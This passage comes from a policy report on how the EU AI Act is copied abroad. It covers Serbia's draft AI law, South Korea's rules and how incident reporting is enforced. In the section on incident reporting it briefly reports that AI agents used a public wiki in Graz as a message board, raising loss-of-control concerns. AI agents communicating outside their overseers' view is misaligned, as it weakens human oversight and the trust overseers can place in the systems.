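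The GDPR also had a longer history behind it than the AI Act. European privacy rules had been spreading for almost four decades before the GDPR, starting with a 1981 treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The AI Act dates from 2024, so the low number of copies so far is weak evidence that it will not spread.

For frontier risk, the most important difference between copying a privacy law and copying an AI law is who benefits. A privacy law in Zambia can protect Zambians from a careless Zambian bank, whatever Google does, so each country that adopts one adds some protection. If Zambia copied the EU's duties on frontier models, it would have no local developer to bind, so the law's whole effect would depend on how a foreign company responded.

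### What twenty jurisdictions copied

The best evidence on which parts of the AI Act have spread elsewhere comes from the August 2026 mapping by Schwab and colleagues. It covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions: four in Europe (France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom), four in the Americas (Brazil, Canada, Chile and Peru), three in Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa), seven in Asia (India, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and the UAE), and Australia. The sample does not include Serbia or Estonia, although the EU laws in the study apply in Estonia. Most of the jurisdictions covered are middle powers with far larger markets than any of the four test cases.

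Five researchers searched official sources between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They kept an instrument (a law, bill, code, guideline or strategy) if it defined a class of general-purpose AI or dealt with a risk specific to such models. They recorded every relevant provision, who had to do what, and how binding the wording was. They also recorded when a completed search found nothing on a subject. In total, they recorded 101 instruments with 382 provisions, and 205 confirmed absences. A language model helped to extract most of the records, and a researcher checked each of these against the original text. Outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

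The researchers chose the twenty partly for regional spread and partly for the languages they could read, so the results may not hold for other states. They worked from assisted translations of Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean texts. They also built their categories partly from the AI Act, which helps explain why the EU scores best. The study's main limit as evidence of diffusion is that it compares texts, so it can show that a Kenyan provision resembles a European one but can seldom show why.

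The AI Act classifies systems as high-risk based on their use, such as sorting job applicants, and classifies general-purpose models based on their capabilities. Schwab and colleagues found that other jurisdictions had adopted the high-risk classification, but that none had adopted the general-purpose class by name and only South Korea had written something comparable into law.

Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions define some kind of general-purpose AI. Their definitions also favor the term "generative AI", which describes models by what they produce, such as text or images. It appears in 27 of the 52 definitions, while "general-purpose AI" appears in eight. More than two-thirds of the definitions do not mention the ability to perform many different tasks, which is what makes a model general-purpose. Fifteen of the seventeen jurisdictions cover a model if it matches a written description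 or produces a certain type of output. Only the EU and South Korea also use a measure of the model itself and let an authority designate models.

Timing may be part of the explanation. The Commission's 2021 draft, which governments around the world read first, had a category for high-risk systems but none for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added one during negotiations. Siegmann and Anderljung, working from the 2021 draft, predicted that the high-risk requirements were especially likely to influence laws elsewhere, and they seem to have been right about this.

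Convenience probably matters as well. A health ministry already supervises hospitals and can add a rule about diagnostic software. About four in five of the public bodies that Schwab and colleagues recorded existed before AI became part of their work. A rule on frontier models would need new expertise, and these jurisdictions have no frontier developers to regulate. Governments have copied the rules they could use and left out those on frontier models, which are the ones that matter for frontier risk.

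Switzerland has not copied either. It has only one instrument in the study and no binding provisions. An expert reviewer attributed this to reliance on the AI Act's reach beyond the EU's borders. If Swiss customers receive the same models and safeguards as German customers, Switzerland has lost nothing by waiting to pass its own law.

### One model under two laws

A state that adopts the idea of a compute threshold but writes its own can end up with a very different rule, as South Korea did. The EU presumes that a model above 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the developer can contest this with evidence that its model is an exception. In South Korea, 10^26 operations is one of three conditions that must all be met, alongside the state-of-the-art and severity tests.

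A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations exceeds the EU's threshold fivefold, so the duties in Article 55 apply unless the developer successfully contests the presumption. The same model reaches only half of South Korea's threshold, so it falls outside the Korean class regardless of the other two conditions. At 2 × 10^26 operations, it would meet the Korean compute condition but could still fall outside the class if it failed either of the other two.

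The largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, is a model of this size. Meta reported about 3.8 × 10^25 operations for it. Such models are no longer the biggest. Any model above California's frontier threshold, also 10^26, would meet the first Korean condition too, so the two laws differ mainly in their coverage of models just below the largest.

The 10^26 threshold that South Korea shares with California also makes it harder to claim that South Korea copied the EU. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used that figure before either of them did. South Korea's drafters may have drawn more on American practice than on the EU's AI Act, or they may have chosen a round number above the compute used to train models at the time.

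Schwab and colleagues write in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but in their detailed findings they count Article 30 of South Korea's framework act as a binding evaluation provision that reaches companies that build models. South Korea is probably best treated as a partial exception, but it is the only one in the sample and is not a small state.

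### What one more small adopter could add

If Serbia copied the EU's duties on frontier models, its law could contribute to AI safety in other countries in three ways, or not at all. Each possibility would leave different evidence.

| Possible contribution | What an observer would expect to see |
|---|---|
| A wider common baseline | A developer extends a safety measure, or drops a plan to leave, after the new state joins |
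| A template for neighbours | A neighbour's law contains choices found in the small state's law but not in the EU's |
| Protection against repeal | The EU drops a duty, the small state keeps it, and developers go on complying |
| Nothing | Developers behave the same way in states that copied and in similar states that did not |

The baseline argument depends partly on how much revenue small states add. Under the previous section's assumptions, a developer would earn about $48 million a year in Serbia and about $3.2 billion in the EU. Adding Serbia to the EU's bloc therefore raises the revenue at stake by 1.5%, which would matter only to a developer already close to leaving. Twenty such states would add 30%, which is not trivial, but someone would first have to persuade them to join.

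A Serbian text could save work for Montenegro or Bosnia and Herzegovina, which have closely related languages and similar legal traditions. But these countries also want to join the EU, so they have to match EU law whatever Serbia writes. In the smoking study, cities copied larger neighbours. A small state's law is most likely to serve as a model if it solves a problem the EU text leaves open, such as deciding which ministry should do the work in a country of two million people.

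Shipan and Volden give some support to the idea that copying a law protects the policy against repeal. They note that a city may pass a weaker version of a state law so that the policy survives if the state repeals the law. A Serbian copy of Article 55 would likewise stay in force if the EU repealed the original. But the developer would then face the duty only in Serbia, and could avoid it by leaving the country at a cost of about $24 million a year. Serbia would also be under pressure to repeal its copy, because a candidate state has to keep up with changes in EU law. Gilardi observes that researchers can also study the abandonment of policies as diffusion.

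The EU postponed its rules on high-risk AI in July 2026. States that copied those rules can keep their own dates or follow the EU's. South Korea's law on high-impact AI, the nearest equivalent, took effect in January 2026 and did not depend on the EU's timetable. The states' choices will show whether copied rules survive when the EU delays the originals, though only for rules on how AI is used.

Nobody can yet run the kind of test that worked for smoking on frontier-model duties, because that study had 675 cities and at most two states have adopted these duties. The closest substitute would be to pair a small state that copies the duties with a similar state that doesn't, and see whether developers treat the two differently. Until someone finds a difference, the best estimate is that one more copy adds nothing.

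### Singapore and the ASEAN guide

Rules can also start in small states. Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and revised it in 2020. This voluntary guidance for organisations that use AI covers internal governance, the degree of human involvement in decisions, operations management, and communication with the people affected.

In February 2024 the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) endorsed its own Guide on AI Governance and Ethics at a meeting of digital ministers that Singapore hosted and chaired. The guide has the same four parts as Singapore's earlier framework, under nearly the same headings. A year later ASEAN added a guide to generative AI, organised around the nine topics of Singapore's 2024 framework on the same subject. By the test Greenleaf used for privacy laws, these shared distinctive features and Singapore's role as chair are strong evidence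 of influence.

American studies found that large cities lead and small ones imitate, but the cities that led were also richer and more cosmopolitan. Singapore has a small population but is the richest and most cosmopolitan country in its region, which may help explain why its neighbours followed it. It also had a finished text when they wanted one, and because the text was not binding, governments with very different political systems could easily accept it.

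That ease came with weak requirements. Kerry and colleagues list ASEAN's work among the voluntary codes, and the 2024 guide mainly advises organisations that design and deploy AI systems. It does not require a frontier developer to test a model or delay a release. Singapore's generative AI framework goes slightly further by recommending that incidents above a certain level of seriousness be reported, but according to Schwab and colleagues it does not set that level. It also defines its scope by output alone, so it covers a small image generator but would not cover a highly capable general model that generated no content.

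The guide may have made binding rules less likely for a time. EU officials had been encouraging Asian governments to adopt laws like the AI Act, but ASEAN chose a voluntary approach that technology companies preferred. Vietnam, an ASEAN member, still passed a binding AI law in December 2025. The law sorts systems by risk, an approach much closer to the EU's than to Singapore's.

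## Serbia and other candidates: copying the EU AI Act before joining

Serbia is writing an AI law largely because it wants to join the European Union. Its officials have less freedom over the text than lawmakers in Chile or South Korea, since the European Commission will compare it with the AI Act and some EU money depends on the result. They also have a problem those lawmakers don't, because the Act relies on the Commission to enforce its rules on frontier models and the Commission has no authority in Serbia.

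### How a candidate takes on EU law

A state that wants to join the EU has to adopt all existing EU law. Negotiators divide this law into 35 chapters, such as food safety and public procurement, and argue mostly about when and how the candidate will comply rather than what the rules should be. AI falls mainly under the chapter on digital transformation and media. Serbia has been a candidate since 2012, and a separate agreement with the EU, in force since 2013, already obliges it to bring its laws gradually closer to the EU's.

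Each year the Commission publishes a report on every candidate. It rates the country's preparation in each negotiating chapter on a scale from "early stage" to "well advanced", and rates the past year's progress separately. A candidate can improve its rating by passing a law that matches the EU's and setting up an authority to apply it. The rating doesn't depend on whether a company in San Francisco then changes what it does, so a ministry has a reason to copy a provision even if nobody expects it to have an effect.

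The Belgrade think tank CEP points out that Serbia must adopt the AI Act before it joins the EU. When the law firm CMS wrote its guide *AI laws and regulation in Serbia*, nobody had announced a precise timeline, but EU funding has since created a deadline. The EU's Growth Plan offers the Western Balkans up to €6 billion in grants and loans between 2024 and 2027, which the Commission pays out as governments complete agreed reforms. In October 2026 the Belgrade weekly Vreme reported in *Veštačka inteligencija po srpskoj meri* ("Artificial intelligence made to Serbian measure") that Serbia had to adopt an AI law, among other things, by the end of the year to receive its share.

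Any version of the AI Act that Serbia passes before joining the EU will be temporary. The Act is a regulation, a kind of EU law that applies directly in every member state, so it will apply in Serbia from the day Serbia joins. Serbia will then have to repeal most of its own version, because the EU's Court of Justice does not let member states replace a regulation with a national duplicate. The agency that the Serbian law creates, and the experience of its staff, could outlast it.

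### Where the law stands in December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Serbia had no AI law and almost no chance of passing one that month. The target date had already changed several times. In May 2024 a legal guide, Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2024*, expected a draft by mid-2025. Šokinjov's *Pravni i etički principi regulisanja veštačke inteligencije* reports that the national AI strategy for 2025–2030 planned for the law to be in force by the end of 2027. Officials then promised it sooner. On 14 August 2026 the public broadcaster RTS, in *Гњатовић*, quoted Marija Gnjatović, state secretary at the science ministry, as giving December as the deadline and denying that Serbia was late.

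Less than four weeks later, President Aleksandar Vučić dissolved parliament and called an election for 25 October. Xinhua's *Serbia's new parliament formally constituted* (2026) reports that a student-backed list won 140 of the 250 seats. The new parliament convened on 17 November and has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to elect a government. European Western Balkans' *Serbia’s new government could be formed by the end of the year* (2026) reports that on 3 December the deputy speaker hoped to have one by the end of the year. Until parliament elects a government, the outgoing cabinet can propose bills only in narrow circumstances.

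The law also had no official draft in early October, only a working version, Vreme reported, and there is no sign of a published draft, a consultation or a vote since. Serbian ministries normally hold at least 20 days of public debate on a major new law before the government sends it to parliament. The new ministers could adopt the working version, rewrite it or put it aside. A law passed in 2027 would miss the deadline for the EU money but meet the one in the national strategy.

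### What the working version contains

The most detailed public account is NALED's *Zakon o veštačkoj inteligenciji* ("Law on Artificial Intelligence"), a ten-page summary from June 2026. NALED is a business association that takes part in the drafting group. It wrote the summary after the group had met once and warned that some provisions would change.

The structure follows the AI Act. Some systems are banned, such as software that predicts crime from a person's profile alone or reads pupils' emotions in class. High-risk systems, including those used in hiring, credit, policing, elections and health care, need documentation, automatic logs and human oversight, and their makers must enter them in a register before use. Chatbots and deepfakes need labels, while spam filters and video games face no requirements. A new AI Agency would keep the register, confirm that high-risk systems comply,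 run a regulatory sandbox for supervised trials and order dangerous systems off the market.

If the Novi Sad clinic's assistant only books appointments, the main duty would be to tell patients that they are talking to a machine. If the assistant also decided which patients were urgent, it would count as triage software, and the Belgrade firm that built it would have to meet the high-risk requirements.

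In *Srbija uskoro dobija prvi zakon o veštačkoj inteligenciji* (2026), a news report from June, Gnjatović said the law would regulate the risks that arise from using AI and not the technology itself. The working version goes further and also places duties on developers of general-purpose models. They would have to register a model with the Agency before putting it on the Serbian market, keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the training material and give information to companies that build high-risk systems on the model. Foreign developers would also need a legal representative in Serbia.

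The drafters also copied the EU's category of models with systemic risk. NALED describes these as extremely large models in worldwide use whose failure or misuse could destabilise markets, threaten security or allow mass manipulation. Its example is the most advanced version of a chatbot that can write complex code for critical infrastructure by itself. But NALED's summary lists no extra duties for such models.

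| | EU AI Act | Serbian working version, as NALED summarises it |
|---|---|---|
| Which models carry systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 operations | A description, with no figure |
| Notice to the authorities | Developer notifies the Commission when a model meets the threshold | Developer registers every general-purpose model before sale |
| Evaluating the model and reducing its risks | Duty for models with systemic risk | None listed |
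| Protecting the weights from theft | Duty for models with systemic risk | None listed |
| Supervisor | The Commission alone | The AI Agency |
| Highest fine for breaking the model rules | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | None listed |

The working version may contain duties that NALED left out of its summary. If the summary is complete, Serbia has copied the name of the category but not the obligations that give it a purpose.

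The highest fine on NALED's list is 2 million dinars, for marketing a banned system or misleading the authorities. That is about €17,000, or $18,700, at the exchange rates printed in Politika's *Конституисањем парламента почео да тече рок од 90 дана* (2026). A developer that earned $48 million a year in Serbia, as assumed earlier, would make that much in under three and a half hours. The fine is low because Serbia's general law on misdemeanours usually caps fines for companies at that amount, so the drafters could not simply insert a percentage of turnover. They could have followed Serbian competition law, which lets the regulator charge a company up to 10% of its annual revenue by a different procedure.

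The Agency's stronger power is to order a product off the market, but a country with a small market can seldom make that threat credible when the product is a popular chatbot.

### An enforcer for the model rules

Article 88 of the AI Act makes the Commission, acting through its AI Office, the only enforcer of the rules on general-purpose models. An Estonian regulator that suspects a developer of skipping an evaluation can ask the Commission to step in, but it cannot demand the model's weights or issue a fine under those rules. This is practical for a single market because developers deal with one supervisor instead of twenty-seven, and Estonia does not need its own specialists in biological weapons.

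A candidate country that copies the EU AI Act's rules has to decide who takes on the Commission's role. Serbia's parliament has no power to assign tasks to an EU institution, so the working version of its law gives the role to the Agency.

To do what the AI Office does, the Agency would need specialists trained to judge whether a test for dangerous biological knowledge was good enough, a secure place to keep confidential results, and some way to respond if a developer refused to cooperate. It would need all of this only until Serbia joins the EU, when the Commission takes over the model rules.

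It is also hard to see when the Agency's decision would matter. Suppose a developer gives the AI Office and the Agency the same safety file for a new model. If both are satisfied, the Agency has added nothing. If the AI Office gets the weights changed, people in Serbia benefit without the Agency's help. If only the Agency objects, it can ban the model in Serbia, but local firms would then lose a tool that their competitors in Croatia keep. The Agency would be useful if it noticed a danger the AI Office had missed, but even then the quickest way to get the model changed would be to tell the AI Office.

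Parliament could instead copy the duties and appoint nobody to enforce them. The text would look complete to an official comparing it with the Act, and developers might comply because they already have the paperwork. But if companies see that nobody enforces part of the law, they may take the rest less seriously, including the high-risk rules, which the Agency could realistically apply to firms in Serbia. Delaying the duties until accession, as Serbian laws sometimes do with other provisions, would make little sense because the Act will apply directly from that day.

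A short clause giving the AI Office's decisions legal effect in Serbia might be more useful. If the Commission ordered a model off the EU market, the Agency would have to order it off the Serbian market too. The Agency would not need testers, and a developer could not keep selling a model in Serbia after the EU had restricted it. Serbian lawyers might object to letting a foreign body's decisions take effect automatically, in which case the Agency could confirm each one.

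CEP seems to expect Serbia to rely on the EU in any case. Its article about ChatGPT for Serbian readers concludes that the service can stay available in candidate countries while the AI Office supervises its provider. Switzerland, which has no AI law, also relies on the EU.

### Copying a text that the EU is changing

The Serbian drafters were working from the AI Act just as the EU was amending it. The European Parliament's position on the Digital Omnibus dates from 16 June 2026 (Council of the EU, *Pojednostavnjenje provedbe usklađenih pravila o umjetnoj inteligenciji*, 2026, Croatian version), and the amendments became law in July. Comparing the amendments with NALED's June summary shows three places where a faithful copy of the Act was already going out of date.

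The working version of Serbia's AI law would take effect eight days after publication and give companies twelve months from then to comply. If parliament had passed it in late December 2026, as officials promised, the high-risk rules would have applied from about January 2028. The EU's own rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, now start in August 2028. A Serbian company selling software that reads X-rays could therefore have had to comply about seven months before a competitor in Zagreb.

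NALED's list of bans also lacks an equivalent of the EU's new ban on systems that generate sexual imagery of children or intimate images of people without their consent.

The third difference is who supervises a developer's own chatbot. Under the working version, the Serbian Agency would do this, whereas its counterparts in the EU have just handed the job over to the AI Office.

The delay from the election gives Serbia time to correct all this. Keeping up with later EU changes will be harder. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which follow the EU's single-market rules without being members, have a joint committee with the EU for taking over new acts and amendments, but Serbia has to pass its own amendments each time. Parliament could leave the dates and the list of high-risk uses to government decrees, which ministers can change quickly. That would give the government more control, though,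 and critics of the working version already think it gives the government too much.

### Rules that arrive as technical standards

Some of the EU's requirements will reach Serbia even if parliament never passes the law. The AI Act requires in general terms that high-risk systems be accurate and robust, and leaves the details to technical standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Once the EU formally lists a standard, companies that follow it can presume they meet the matching part of the Act.

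Serbia's standards institute has been a full member of CEN and CENELEC since 2017. Members must adopt every European standard as a national one and withdraw any conflicting national standards. These standards are voluntary, but a Serbian hospital can require them in a tender, and a Belgrade firm that wants German customers will follow them.

Serbian engineers can join the standards committees and comment on drafts, a greater role than Serbian ministers had in writing the Act. But under a 2022 EU regulation, only bodies from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) can make the final decisions on standards that the Commission has requested.

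Even if Serbia uses the same standards as the EU, a firm that passes an assessment in Belgrade may need another before it can sell in Germany, unless the EU agrees to recognise Serbian testing bodies. These standards are mainly for high-risk systems, while frontier developers follow the EU's code of practice, in which no Serbian authority has a formal role.

### Do the copied provisions fit Serbia?

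Businesses mostly worry about cost. At an event that NALED held in June 2026, its representative Irena Đorđević Šušić asked for access to the sandbox to be simple, fast and, where possible, free for startups. Neda Trifunović of the startup Reputeo warned that too much regulation without incentives could slow innovation. NALED runs the project behind the event with the tobacco company Philip Morris International and has government support. NALED says it will use its place in the drafting group to seek a better balance between protecting the public and encouraging innovation.

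Ana Toskić Cvetinović of Partneri Srbija, a civil society organisation, told Vreme that the working version looks almost copied from the AI Act, but that it leaves out safeguards exactly where Serbia needs them, on the rule of law, independent institutions and human rights.

Toskić Cvetinović's biggest objection is that the Serbian law exempts defence. The EU left defence out of the AI Act because member states govern it themselves. Serbia's parliament has no such division of powers, so it would be copying the exemption without the reason for it. She goes further, saying the exemption cannot apply to a state outside the EU. That seems too strong, since parliament is free to exempt its army, but it should have to justify that choice on its merits. She points to press reports about a drone factory that opened in Belgrade in cooperation with Israel.

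She also objects that the government would appoint the Agency's director and approve its budget, and that the role the EU gives civil society and universities is missing. She finds the guarantees for sensitive data, such as health records, weaker than those in the Act or in current Serbian law. The government is rewriting its data protection law at the same time. IAPP's *Serbia's draft personal data protection law* describes a draft that grows from 102 to 175 articles. According to Vreme, the draft would limit people's rights when someone processes their data for AI. Toskić Cvetinović suspects a coordinated effort to lower protection. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) already calls Serbia's enforcement of data protection "relatively mild".

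The rules on facial recognition support her wider point about copying. NALED reports that the working version of the AI law bans live biometric identification in public places, except under a court order that limits the time and area. In an emergency, the authorities could start without an order and seek approval within 24 hours. The EU has a similar exception, but police can use it only in member states that have passed a law allowing it. Serbia's interior ministry withdrew draft police laws with biometric surveillance powers in 2021 and 2022, after campaigns by the digital-rights group SHARE Foundation and others. Depending on its final wording, the exception in the AI law could give the police those powers.

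A duty to respect copyright, copied from the EU AI Act, would also mean something different in Serbia. In the EU, developers can generally copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the owners have opted out. Serbia has not adopted those exceptions, so a company generally needs the owner's explicit permission, according to *Intellectual Property 2026* (Pajović, Simić Pajović and colleagues, 2026). A developer could therefore train on Serbian newspapers in line with EU law and still breach the Serbian duty. It is unclear whether Serbian courts would apply that duty to training done in Virginia, and no developer is likely to retrain a model while that remains unsettled.

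Most of this debate is about how Serbian companies and the Serbian state use AI. The Agency's independence matters for frontier models too, because a director who depends on the cabinet is unlikely to confront an American developer while ministers are seeking American investment.

### Other candidates

By the end of 2025, none of the five other candidates considered here had a general AI law in force. How useful it would be for them to copy the EU AI Act depends partly on how long they expect to wait to join the EU.

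Montenegro hopes to join the EU in 2028. A Montenegrin version of the model rules might last a year or two before the Act replaced it, so the government would do better to prepare its authorities for the Act itself. North Macedonia has been a candidate since 2005, and a dispute with Bulgaria has held up its negotiations. A law it copied now could stay in force for many years, so it would have more EU amendments to keep up with.

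Ukraine is not a small state, but it is also a candidate that chose to wait. Its digital ministry's 2023 roadmap starts with voluntary tools, such as codes of conduct and a sandbox, and leaves a binding law modelled on the AI Act for later. Moldova also began with a policy paper. After the Omnibus, waiting looks reasonable, since neither country has old deadlines to repeal.

Albania has been quicker to use AI than to regulate it. In September 2025 its government named Diella, a virtual assistant that runs on an OpenAI model, as minister for public procurement. It had earlier announced plans to use OpenAI's technology to help align Albanian law with EU law.

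All five would have the same trouble finding an enforcer for the model rules. They could jointly ask the Commission to extend the AI Office's supervision to their markets by agreement. The EU set a modest precedent in January 2026, when it brought Ukraine and Moldova into its mobile roaming area. But roaming rules govern phone companies in the countries concerned, and an agreement on frontier models would mostly give the AI Office more markets to cover, without new information about the models.

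### The three tests

The working version would apply to frontier developers, which most AI laws outside the EU do not. A developer would have to register its models and appoint someone in Belgrade to handle correspondence. Neither requirement affects how it trains, tests or secures a model so, judging by NALED's summary, the draft fails the test of influence on frontier risk.

The copied rules would also add little to what developers already do. Developers already write the technical documentation and the training summary for the EU, and registration would be only a little new work. Adding the EU's duties to evaluate models and reduce their risks would not help, since developers already owe those duties to the AI Office.

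Enforcement is the weakest part. There is no listed fine for breaking the model rules, and the supervisor answers to the cabinet. Fines alone would not be enough, because the Agency would still need to know something about a model that the developer and the AI Office do not.

Registration could help with that if the Agency required developers to run the Serbian-language tests suggested earlier in order to register. Developers would report their results, a few linguists and scientists would check a sample, and the Agency would report any weaknesses to the developer and the AI Office. The working version would give Serbia a register that could hold these results, but NALED's summary includes no requirement to produce them.

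## Whether these laws are enforced

Serbia's planned AI Agency could fine a company about €17,000, which is very little for a foreign developer. Many AI rules elsewhere have no penalty, and some have no regulator. Whether anyone enforces a rule depends on its legal form, the wording of the duty, the powers of the body in charge and what that body does in practice. People often confuse these, partly because a rule's legal form is easier to look up than what the body does in practice.

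### Binding laws and weak duties

A binding statute may only tell companies to try. South Korea's AI law says that companies "shall endeavor" to assess how high-impact AI affects people's rights, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. By contrast, Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI is not legally binding, but it uses the language of requirements throughout. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies and officials understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

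The study found that only 85 of the 382 provisions it covered were binding. The EU had 26 of these, Brazil 18, the United Kingdom 12 and South Korea eight. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had none. Those ten include France and Germany, which rely on the EU's binding rules, and apparently the UAE, whose only two binding provisions apply in a financial free zone in Dubai.

The provisions often sounded more binding than they were. Ninety-four were worded as requirements, but most of those were in documents that are not legally binding. Another 181 were recommendations, and only 32 of these were backed by a body with enforcement powers that expected companies to comply or explain why they had not.

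Enforcement powers are even rarer among the bodies that know most about AI. Just under half of the 144 public bodies in the study could enforce something, but most of those with powers were older ministries and regulators. Thirty-one bodies had been created for AI, and only four of them had enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two Emirati bodies and a Kenyan commissioner so far only proposed in a bill. Eleven jurisdictions had a body that evaluates AI, but only the AI Office could act on the results. In the UK, the developer decides whether to submit a model to the AI Security Institute and what to do if testers find a dangerous capability.

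Schwab and colleagues recorded the powers the law gives each body, without checking whether it had the staff or money to use them. Their figures therefore show where enforcement is legally possible, and it probably happens in fewer places.

### Does South Korea require developers to test their models?

The study's summary and detailed findings differ on this because only the findings count Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as such a duty. The law itself supports the summary.

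Article 30 of South Korea's AI law is titled, in English, "Support for verification and certification of safety and trustworthiness of artificial intelligence" (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, lists it among the law's voluntary measures. The minister provides information, administrative help and money so that smaller companies can have their systems certified. Companies must also try to obtain certification before they offer high-impact AI, meaning systems for uses such as health care, energy supply and loan decisions. This duty depends on how people use a system rather than on what the model can do. The law sets no fine for ignoring Article 30, and the Korean law firm Shin & Kim leaves it out of its table of companies' obligations.

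Article 32 binds the developers of the largest models. They must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry. A developer could hardly meet these duties without testing its model, but the article does not prescribe any test. South Korea is therefore an exception because it requires developers to assess risk, but like the other countries it does not require them to evaluate models. The duty to send the results to the ministry is also unusual. Fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions that Schwab and colleagues found require anyone to share the assessment with a named authority.

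The ministry can inspect a company's records and order it to correct a violation. It can fine a company for breaching Article 32 only if the company disobeys such an order, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $21,000. The developer assumed earlier, with $30 billion in annual revenue, would take in that much in 22 seconds. The duty is already binding, but the Ministry of Science and ICT (2025) promised a grace period of at least a year before any fines, so a developer that refuses to cooperate faces no financial penalty until late January 2027 at the earliest.

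### The four parts of a reporting duty

Some of the most useful information about frontier risk comes from things that have already gone wrong. Schwab and colleagues break a duty to report serious incidents into four parts:

- an addressee, the body that receives the report;
- a trigger, the event that makes a report necessary;
- a deadline;
- a consequence for failing to report.

A company can usually avoid a reporting requirement that lacks either a consequence for noncompliance or a fixed deadline. Of the 27 reporting provisions in the study, 19 had no stated consequence, and only three had both a consequence and a fixed deadline. Two of those three were in the EU AI Act, and the third applied to Brazil's courts.

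| Provision | Addressee | Trigger | Deadline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (models with systemic risk) | AI Office | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Brazilian resolution on AI in the courts | Another state body | Adverse event involving generative AI | 72 hours | Corrective action |
| South Korean guidelines for finance | Financial supervisor | AI incident that could grow into a systemic risk | "Immediately" | None |

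Events in September 2026 tested Article 55, the provision that matters most for frontier developers. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had been using a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission told Reuters that the company had filed an incident report. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall") that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived. The technology news site The Next Web had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about the agents' use of the wiki weeks before the company confirmed it.

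It was clear who had to comply, and a large fine was possible. The deadline is hard to enforce, because lawyers could argue for months about whether a delay of several weeks was "undue". If the limit were 15 days, as in California's SB 53, an official would only have to compare two dates. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms, but it is voluntary.

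It is also uncertain which incidents must be reported. Under the Act, a serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Agents leaving each other messages on somebody else's wiki may not meet this definition, though people worried about loss of control would very much want to know about it. No jurisdiction in the study had a binding duty to report near misses, in which serious harm almost happens.

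One argument for leaving out penalties is that companies that fear a fine may report less. India's planned national database of AI incidents deliberately carries no threat of punishment. Reporting without penalties may work for a hospital that has nothing to gain from hiding a software fault, but it is riskier with frontier developers, because often only the developer knows that an incident took place.

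### Serbia's data protection law as a precedent

In 2018, Serbia's parliament passed a data protection law closely modelled on the EU's GDPR. The law took effect in August 2019, and its record since then gives some idea of what would happen to a Serbian copy of the AI Act.

Serbia's data protection law copies the GDPR's duties but not its fines. Under the GDPR, a European authority can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. The Serbian law keeps to the country's usual limit on misdemeanour fines, so a company can be fined at most about €17,000 for a single offence. The data protection commissioner can issue fixed fines of 100,000 dinars (about €850) for some lesser breaches, but has to ask a misdemeanour court to impose a larger one. The commissioner's office has roughly a hundred employees, who also handle complaints about access to government documents. It relies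 mostly on inspections, warnings and orders.

It has still had some influence, especially on the Serbian state. When the interior ministry wanted to use cameras with facial recognition in Belgrade, the law required it to assess the effect on people's privacy first. In November 2019 the commissioner found that the ministry's assessment did not meet the legal requirements. This gave campaigners an official finding to cite, and it took little more than a few lawyers' time at the commissioner's office.

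The law also produced a small response from Google. Companies without an office in Serbia must appoint a local representative if they handle the data of people there. In 2019 the SHARE Foundation called on large technology companies to do so and complained to the commissioner about Google and Facebook. Google appointed a representative in 2020. The possible fine can hardly have worried the company, so publicity and the low cost of complying better explain its decision.

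The working version of Serbia's AI law contains the same duty. The Google case suggests that at least some developers would comply, though, like Google, they would not have to change a product to do so.

According to IAPP, the justice ministry published its draft of the new data protection law on 30 July 2026 and took comments until 10 September. The draft would require an impact assessment and the commissioner's opinion for high-risk AI systems that process personal data. It would let companies rely on "legitimate interest" to train AI on personal data only in exceptional cases. It would also separate the rules for the police and security services from those for everyone else, which critics of the 2018 law had wanted.

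These changes would give the commissioner more work. Fines would stay low unless parliament also bypassed the general limit in misdemeanour law, as it did for competition cases. The commissioner would also need staff who understand how developers train models, and such people can earn much more in the private sector.

### Late starts inside the EU

EU membership does not guarantee prompt enforcement either. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the national authorities that would apply the AI Act and to give the Commission a single point of contact. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had provided a contact, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the stage of real enforcement") (高, 2026). Some of the others may have chosen an authority without completing the formalities.

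Estonia also missed the August 2025 deadline, despite its reputation for digital government. Its government planned to give much of the work to the Consumer Protection and Technical Regulatory Authority, which already checks the safety of products such as toys and electrical goods. Using an existing body saves a small country from recruiting a new director, lawyers and inspectors, but that body still needs a legal mandate and staff who know about AI.

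The delays had practical effects. For example, the Act's ban on software that reads pupils' emotions in class has applied since February 2025. In a country that had not named an authority, a parent might not have known where to complain about a school, and an official who received the complaint might have had no power to investigate it.

The delays mattered much less for frontier risk, because the AI Office supervises the models. Officials in Brussels could still question OpenAI even though Estonia's authority was late. But if member states with a binding deadline and years of warning were this slow, Serbia is unlikely to have a working AI Agency twelve months after it passes a law.

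### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

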